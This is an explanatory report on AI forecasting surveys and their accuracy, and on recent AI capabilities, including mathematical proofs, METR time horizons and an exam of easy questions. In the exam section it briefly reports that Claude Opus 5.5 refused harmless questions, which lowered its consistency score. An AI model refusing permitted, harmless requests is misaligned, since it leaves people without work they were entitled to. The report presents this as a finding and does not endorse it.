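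There is a good case for combining the HLMI and FAOL answers. If HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event, the two questions ask the same thing in different words, and AI Impacts already combines its fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers. Reporting the dates separately also lets writers choose whichever they prefer. But averaging two contradictory answers doesn't show which is closer to what researchers believe. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" here, and is only moderately confident that combining the questions is an improvement.

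Adamczewski has even less confidence in using medians, and rates the chance that they improve on means as "very low". Medians were chosen for convenience, because taking the median probability for each year gives the same curve as taking the median year for each probability, which isn't true of means.

Medians also make the forecast look more certain, because they discard the extremes. The combined median curve for FAOL reaches 80% in 2103, but the mean curve doesn't reach it until 2843, because a minority of respondents who think full automation is extremely remote lower the average. For FAOL in 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large group of respondents near 0% and another near 100%, so any single summary figure for those years matches very few respondents' views.

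Analyzing the same answers in a different but defensible way can move the date by 26 years, from 2047 to 2073. The reanalysis doesn't show that the later date is a better forecast.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

No method of averaging can recover the opinions of people who did not reply. In 2023 AI Impacts wrote to 20,066 authors. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of the people reached took part, compared with 17% the year before.

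AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method, by Katja Grace, who leads ESPAI, defends the 15% response rate as typical or even high for such a survey. An analysis of 199 online surveys suggests a response rate of around 10% for mailings of more than 20,000, and a similar survey of AI researchers reported in 2025 got 4%. But a normal response rate doesn't guarantee a representative sample. If the 85% who didn't respond have different opinions, the results will be biased even with thousands of replies.

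AI Impacts tried to keep opinions from influencing who took part in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, AI Impacts offered payment to 1,003 researchers and none to another 1,003. Those offered payment replied much more often, so AI Impacts then offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes. Of the people who answered anything, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it, so it is unlikely that many people left because they disliked a question.

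Grace and colleagues also looked up public information about random samples of 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average invited researcher, women 66% and authors with at least 1,000 citations 69%. Most of these traits had little connection with people's forecasts.

Region was the main exception. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were 84% as likely as average to respond. Correcting for this would make the combined date slightly earlier. For example, if they made up 40% of the people invited, they would be about 34% of the respondents, and the correction would be less than a year.

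The regional gap creates a bigger problem for comparisons over time, because if the proportion of Asian-educated authors at these venues rises, the HLMI date will move earlier even if no individual changes their mind. Neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on the forecasts, so seniority probably doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap, with researchers educated in Asia expecting a 49% shorter wait than those educated in North America.

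These checks can only detect bias linked to traits in public records, which don't show enthusiasm for AI. But only 7.6% of the survey's respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the subject can't have dominated the sample. That figure also means that more than nine in ten were forecasting something they hadn't studied closely.

### What LEAP does differently

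LEAP's organisers survey their panel about once a month. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Most of the experts aren't computer scientists. Of the 277 experts who answered LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, 60 were economists and 97 were research staff at policy think tanks.

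When a forecast changes between two ESPAI rounds, some of the change may come from having different respondents. Surveying the same people again avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues tried this in 2019 with people who had answered in 2016. The group's median moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas comparing two different samples showed a move only from 2058 to 2060. But they could match the answers of only 49 people, too few for the 14-year change to be statistically significant. LEAP's panel is several times larger.

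Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, and Murphy and colleagues analysed 1.7 million words of these explanations. The explanations can show whether a panelist who gave a late date was thinking about robots, regulation or the cost of computing. ESPAI collects mostly numbers, which is one reason the gap between HLMI and FAOL is so hard to explain. Murphy and colleagues could also attribute roughly half the variation in the forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between experts, whereas ESPAI's averaged curve combines the two.

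Many of LEAP's questions will have answers soon. In Wave 8, for example, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks AI can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. That question resolves at the end of 2026, so the organisers can then see which panelists forecast well without waiting until 2050. This helps only if people who forecast the next year well also forecast the next 25 well, which nobody can yet check for AGI.

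A question that resolves clearly may also miss what people care about. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports on a question about when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models, but someone who wanted to know whether governments would step in would probably count it.

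LEAP's two-step AGI question also lets people answer that AGI may never arrive, because they don't have to express that doubt with a probability curve that ends at 100%.

Survey results are still sensitive to wording. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) criticised how the institute reported its question about the "rapid" scenario. The average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose that scenario, and the institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. However, an expert who was sure progress would be moderate could give the same answer if they expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute later corrected its report. Experts who think about AI every month may also come to differ from colleagues who don't.

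### Reading a survey headline

In ESPAI's 2023 results, AI researchers forecast human-level AI by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. The 13-year change is more trustworthy than the date, because AI Impacts used nearly the same method in both surveys, so the method's faults affect both dates and partly cancel out. They don't cancel when 2047 is compared with a date from a survey that used a different method. Asking for probabilities at fixed years instead of years at fixed probabilities was enough to produce a 17-year difference, so a gap of that size between two surveys may not reflect any difference in what their respondents believe.

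The headline also leaves out the 2116 date for FAOL, as do most people who cite the survey. In a small sample of 20 articles citing it, Adamczewski found seven that gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the earlier HLMI date, and one gave both.

Sarma and colleagues report both dates but wrongly write that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, although respondents were told to ignore adoption. This error makes the 69-year gap between the dates look sensible, when it is an unexplained inconsistency.

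"Expect" is misleading too, because it presents an even chance as a prediction. Adamczewski recommends giving two points on the curve instead. In the combined analysis, automation of all tasks or occupations is 20% likely to be feasible by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. These figures still don't show how much the experts disagreed. For 2048, a quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the curve in ESPAI's published charts shows how precisely the survey measured the average, not how widely the answers varied. It gets narrower as more people reply, even if they disagree just as much.

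The method also greatly affects the early part of the curve. AI Impacts' HLMI curve reaches 20% in 2031, while Adamczewski's combined curve doesn't reach it until 2048.

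## How accurate have expert forecasts of AI been?

The best-known early forecasts of AI were far too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be largely solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said he was misquoted.

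Famous failures are a poor sample of forecasts because people remember them for being wrong. In their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a wider collection of 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's, which would suggest that expertise adds little.

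The finding about experts was a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts pointed out that the public dataset had no column separating experts from other people. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person arrived at a prediction, and they agreed they had. When AI Impacts sorted the predictors into groups, people who worked specifically on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers, as they do in current surveys.

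The mistake didn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years, which does look like a stock answer, but that answer could still turn out to be right. A forecast of 15 to 25 years made in 2012 gave a date between 2027 and 2037, and the safety leaders and Metaculus users polled in 2026 both had a median of 2033.

### ESPAI's milestones

ESPAI's questions about specific tasks can be checked much sooner than those about HLMI. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander graded the 32 tasks from the 2016 and 2022 surveys as of 2023. Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, admits that deciding when AI first achieved something is hard and somewhat subjective. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, uses the performance of a human expert or professional as the standard for most tasks.

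The table gives the median forecasts for some of the tasks. The outcomes are Alexander's, except for the one about theorems.

| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs, such as a sorting algorithm | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Explain an AI's moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
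| Write an essay for a high school history class | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | Not by 2023 |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a human | 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |

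The 2016 respondents' forecasts had held up well by 2023. Alexander counted six tasks that they had expected too early and six too late. Only one result was outside their 90% confidence interval. They had been 90% sure that AI would beat people at Angry Birds by then, and it hadn't.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Nine of the tasks happened earlier than their median date and none happened later. That count was bound to be lopsided because the earliest median date was 2024, so no task could be late by 2023. However, respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If the forecasts were well calibrated, only about three of the 32 tasks should ever arrive that early.

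AI had already done some of the tasks when the survey went out. An AI called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to do this in 2027. The respondents may have assumed that the survey wouldn't ask about something AI could already do. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five tasks that ChatGPT achieved three months after the survey closed, which the median respondent had expected to take between four and ten years.

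Alexander suggests that many respondents chose a number of years that sounded right for an easy, medium or hard problem. The extreme version of this is Platt's Law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always put it about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for the median task moved three years later. That is halfway between keeping the same date and repeating the same wait, which would have moved the date six years later.

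Respondents also misjudged which tasks were hard. In the 2022 survey, the task they expected first was playing Angry Birds, and the correlation between how soon they expected a task and whether it had been achieved was only about 0.1 to 0.2.

### Mathematics

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. Todd reports that in the 2024 round of ESPAI, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, roughly 30 years away, as in Platt's Law. Grace and colleagues had found a wait of 27 years in the 2023 survey. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each.

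Todd dates the first solution to September 2026, when OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI model. The community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof the next day and reported this in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

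In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as having guided the approach to the proof until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line." Whether this meets ESPAI's milestone depends on how strictly one reads the milestone. Grace and colleagues summarise the task as solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", and they count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. The definition of HLMI includes the word "unaided", but this summary doesn't. Still, the question is about what AI can do, so a strict reader could insist that the AI find the whole proof without a mathematician's guidance.

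The proof meets the milestone on the looser reading and arguably falls short on the strict one, but 2054 was much too late on either. On the strict reading, that date would be right only if AI needed decades more to do Alpöge's share of the work. AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems by October, according to Todd.

LEAP's question is less open to dispute. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Alpöge's proof clearly meets that condition. The 60% forecast wasn't a mistake, but the proof came 14 years before the deadline.

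Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Todd had expected AI to struggle much more with new ideas than with difficult problems that have known answers. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the progress. He made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Experts against superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By 2025 the answers to 38 of the questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved:

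| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. This doesn't necessarily mean that the experts understood AI better, because experts were also more optimistic about climate technology, and there they were less accurate. In 2024 machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air. The median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the median climate expert 0.60 million. People who specialise in a technology may expect more of it, which makes their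 forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical individual in either group did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still not clearly better than extending the trend.

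AI may be harder to forecast than most subjects. Alexander cites forecaster Vasco Grilo's analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical rule by 1.25 points on average, but by only 0.88 on the 56 questions about AI. The smaller margin could also mean that Metaculus asks harder questions about AI.

### LEAP's forecasts and the AI Digest survey

LEAP's panelists have underestimated AI progress, as the tournament's did. In late 2025 they forecast the best AI score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

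The benchmark is small, so solving a few more problems looked like five years of progress in a few weeks. A reader commented below the institute's post that the hard set had 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had already solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Todd gives a higher score, 53% by the end of 2025. The benchmark's problems change over time, which may explain the difference.

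The forecasting error on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, is harder to explain away. Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel forecast. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

In spring 2026 the panelists forecast METR's end-of-year time horizon at an 80% success rate. The highest figure so far was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Todd had predicted six hours by the end of 2026 and in October considered that on track.

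Some forecasters did much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who took a survey by the website AI Digest. They were mainly followers of the site, most had no more than a few years' experience in AI, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecasts were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research tasks, but were 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, and seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests the repair of real software.

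Even people who expected fast progress sometimes underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. They were furthest off on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

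### Todd's comparison and the optimistic misses

Todd compared several groups' forecasts of AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

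The *AI 2027* scenario was among the most accurate forecasts. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, estimates that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. The authors' median forecasts were later than 2027, so they expected roughly this lag. Revenue, however, has grown faster than in the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

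Company heads were the main group who were too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. If they said something would happen in six months, it usually took six to 18 months. This rule of thumb may be useful for product announcements, but it gives no reason to assume that a five-year forecast of AGI will also be at most a year late.

Todd chose the items and scored the forecasts, including Todd's own. Another writer could choose items that make forecasters look too optimistic. Todd does include some unflattering items, such as a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Todd also says that most forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP or employment by now.

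Some of Todd's explanations apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether a recent speed-up would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow an S-shaped curve, on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a benchmark with low scores looks further from being solved than it is.

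A different selection gives a very different picture. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven predictions and graded four of them as misses:

- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
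- Elon Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Geoffrey Hinton predicted in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and said that people should stop training as radiologists.

The only correct prediction was Eliezer Yudkowsky's, made in a bet with Paul Christiano, that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Five predictions are too few to estimate a success rate, especially since highly publicized predictions tend to be extreme. The website's verdict on Hinton also confuses capability with employment. It is based on the number of American radiologists, which rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that it would have been bad advice to stop training radiologists, but not whether deep learning reads scans better than they do.

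The forecasts that proved too optimistic were mostly about AI taking over a whole kind of work, while most of those that proved too pessimistic were about test scores and mathematical problems. Revenue is an important exception, because companies earned money from AI faster than even enthusiasts expected.

### From benchmarks to AGI dates

No AGI forecast from the recent surveys has reached its target date. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses, because it prevents anyone from checking whether events given a 50% chance happen half the time. The median date in Michie's 1972 survey was 2022, which passed without AGI. But Michie's respondents knew only the computers of their day, so their error is weak evidence about forecasts by people who use AI every day.

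Skill at forecasting benchmarks doesn't seem to be linked to any particular view of the long term. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-run risks. One reason may be that people can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI cites Eli Lifland, who had a median AGI date of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress toward AGI.

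Still, researchers whose forecasts for mathematics were decades too late could well be too late on HLMI. In 2023, as a group, they expected a Millennium Prize problem to be solved in about 2050 and HLMI to arrive in 2047. A Millennium Prize problem has now been solved, so if they were right that the two are similarly hard, HLMI should be close.

Researchers may instead have been wrong about mathematics in particular. The 2022 respondents could barely predict which tasks AI would master first, so early success on one hard task is weak evidence about the others. HLMI also requires machines to do every task, so its date depends on the last one they master. AI proved theorems sooner than researchers expected but has taken longer to fold laundry, and even a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't be HLMI if it couldn't fold laundry as well and as cheaply as a person. The mathematical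 results are stronger evidence that AGI will come earlier than the panel expects if AGI is defined by non-physical work, as in LEAP's question.

Loose definitions make it harder to learn from past forecasts. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought AI could already automate 21.5% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that this would rise to 40% in five years. The five years ended in 2023, but the forecast is very hard to score because there is no agreed way to measure the share of paid tasks AI could do. Katja Grace, writing for AI Impacts, describes ESPAI's forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think them highly reliable.

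The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, a test the organisers chose to avoid arguments over the definition. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If Bostrom does affirm it, both groups will have been badly wrong, the superforecasters more so. If he doesn't, both forecasts will look reasonable, and the result will do little to show which group's forecasts for 2047 to trust.

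## What can general-purpose AI systems do, and where do they fail?

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and in November Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are hard to reconcile with the complaint that AI has produced few breakthroughs. Yet leading models still sometimes miscount the coffee mugs in a picture. Because their abilities are so uneven, a list of successes can't show how close they are to AGI.

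### Two results in mathematics

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with unit spacing, nearly every point has four neighbors at that distance, which makes about two pairs per point. Other arrangements have more, but Erdős conjectured that the number of pairs per point grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. In its announcement of the result, OpenAI (2026) quotes a 2005 book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in combinatorial geometry.

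An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. As the blog Computational Complexity (2026) explains, there are sets of n points, for arbitrarily large n, with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε greater than zero. That is at least n^ε pairs per point, a fixed power of n. Lijie Chen used the model to produce the result, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified it, and the technical paper lists OpenAI as its only author.

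An OpenAI model's solution to a famous math problem impressed outside mathematicians who saw it early. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Fields Medal winner Tim Gowers calling the solution a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was exciting in itself.

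According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known mathematical tools, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Several experts said that proving Erdős right would have been mathematically richer, because such proofs usually need new insights that help with other problems. Jacob Tsimerman, another Toronto mathematician, thinks AI's advantage is partly that it can explore difficult territory for longer than people can without getting overwhelmed.

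The far more famous Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, and states that all of the function's non-trivial zeros lie on one line. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that people claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong. Alpöge, a serious number theorist, announced a proof in a four-page note and released about 17 million lines of code in the proof language Lean instead of a conventional paper.

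A computer can confirm that every step of such a proof is valid, but the code might still prove something other than the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers ruled this out. Experts had already vetted a statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. The volunteers put that statement in a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. They then ran several proof checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. Two of the checkers have been mathematically proven to never accept a false proof.

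Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. An independently written checker examined almost 1.5 million declarations, such as definitions and lemmas, and found no errors. Rubinstein ran these checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. This shouldn't reduce confidence in the results, because they come from the checkers and other people can repeat the tests without Claude.

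Mathematicians could therefore be sure that the hypothesis was true before they could explain why in ordinary mathematical language. Two days after the announcement, Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The draft still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

The two results are evidence of somewhat different abilities. As far as the published accounts show, OpenAI's model produced the geometry result without a mathematician working with it on the argument. Alpöge guided the early approach to the Riemann proof, so that proof shows what an expert and an AI can do together. Both results are clearly breakthroughs, but in a field where a computer or an expert can check an answer conclusively.

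### Long tasks and how METR measures them

METR's time horizons measure the length of the tasks that an AI system can finish. In the original study, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on research and software tasks, including 66 new short ones. They then gave the same tasks to AI models and measured how the success rate fell as the tasks got longer.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. In a simple form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours is:

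p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon and b determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. If b is 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have a 90% chance of completing a task that takes a person three hours, an 80% chance on a 6.75-hour task and a 20% chance on a 108-hour task. The hours are human working time, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the AI works for 27 hours.

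In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them tenfold in a year. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196 days over its whole record, or less than a fourfold increase per year. Kinniment and colleagues also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimization tasks.

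According to the rest of their title, these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR's older set of tasks had become too easy, because the latest models could do all but a few of them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes the resulting uncertainty about Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had relatively few very long tasks, and it had guessed the human time for many of them instead of measuring it. Cotra, who works at METR, still thought progress had been faster than expected.

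These uncertainties affect the length of a horizon more than the speed of its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, if as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. With such an error, the November figure of 27 hours could instead be 12 or 62 hours. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

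Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people take, so this objection applies mainly to older models.

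The Riemann proof also led to an example of long software work outside a test. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of the proof. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein confirmed that it proves the same five theorems and passes the same kinds of check. People took part, so the rewrite doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. The task was also unusually well suited to AI, because the checkers could test at every stage whether the shorter code still worked.

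### Judgment and professional work

Much professional work lacks such feedback, and AI systems have a weaker record on that work. METR's update included tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes one in which models had to design new tests of AI systems. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

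Models have improved even at designing tests. The newest, such as Claude Opus 5.5, were rated "borderline above the bar", while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. It is also hard to collect enough graded attempts to train a model on, because so few people can say what a good answer looks like.

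Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for signs that AI progress had sped up. The three measures that showed acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that other abilities may not have improved as quickly. This difference would explain why a system can help prove the Riemann hypothesis before it can design a useful experiment.

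AI companies' own data raise similar doubts about using METR's horizons to predict performance at work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates the size of the gap, using the models' scores on an index of other benchmarks to estimate their METR horizons at an 80% success rate. The estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one in Google's.

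Those ratios are rough, because Naam compared real work with estimated METR horizons instead of measured ones. Real assignments also differ from test tasks in many ways. For example, an employee describing a task may leave out something colleagues already know, or change their mind halfway through. Even if Naam's ratios are several times too large, a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over three days of an employee's work and expect a usable result half the time.

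In *Your AI agent isn't as capable as you think, research finds*, Dunham (2026) reported in June that AI agents also rarely met professional standards on a benchmark of professional work from the company Scale AI. Several stronger models have come out since, so the result may understate what agents can do now. It still contrasts sharply with METR's finding that models match skilled people on coding tasks. Many coding tasks are complete once the program passes its tests, but a client can reject a factually correct report for emphasizing the wrong things.

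### Mistakes on easy questions

A system can also fail on questions that need no expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants that need the same skill. Every model answered each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. On this stricter measure, the same five models averaged 86%.

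A single mistake can greatly lower the stricter score. Suppose a model attempts each of the four questions in a group six times and makes one mistake. It has answered 23 out of 24 correctly, or 96%. But there are 15 ways to choose four of the six attempts at the question it once got wrong, and only five of them leave out the mistake, so its score for the group is one third.

Models also differ more on consistency, the stricter measure. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 98% on a single try and 92% for consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91% and 63%, although refusals to answer harmless questions lowered its consistency score by about four points.

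About half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes. A model that failed one question usually got the other three variants in the group right, so it rarely lacked the skill altogether. Different models also tended to fail the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models tested made mistakes on the same one.

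Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, or miscounted objects. They also had trouble with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Only 58% of the exam's questions include a picture, so the number of pictures doesn't fully explain the high share of visual errors. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of a puzzle and missed the detail that had changed.

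Giving a model more time to reason helps much less with pictures than with text. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistency score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. If a model misreads an image, reasoning for longer often just builds on the mistake.

The exam makes models look less reliable than they would on a random selection of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of earlier models had got wrong. They also didn't let the models use tools, so a system that can crop and enlarge an image might do better. Individual people were right 91% of the time on the original questions in the final exam, below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody asked them to answer 16 related questions in a row, so the exam doesn't show that people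 are more consistent than models.

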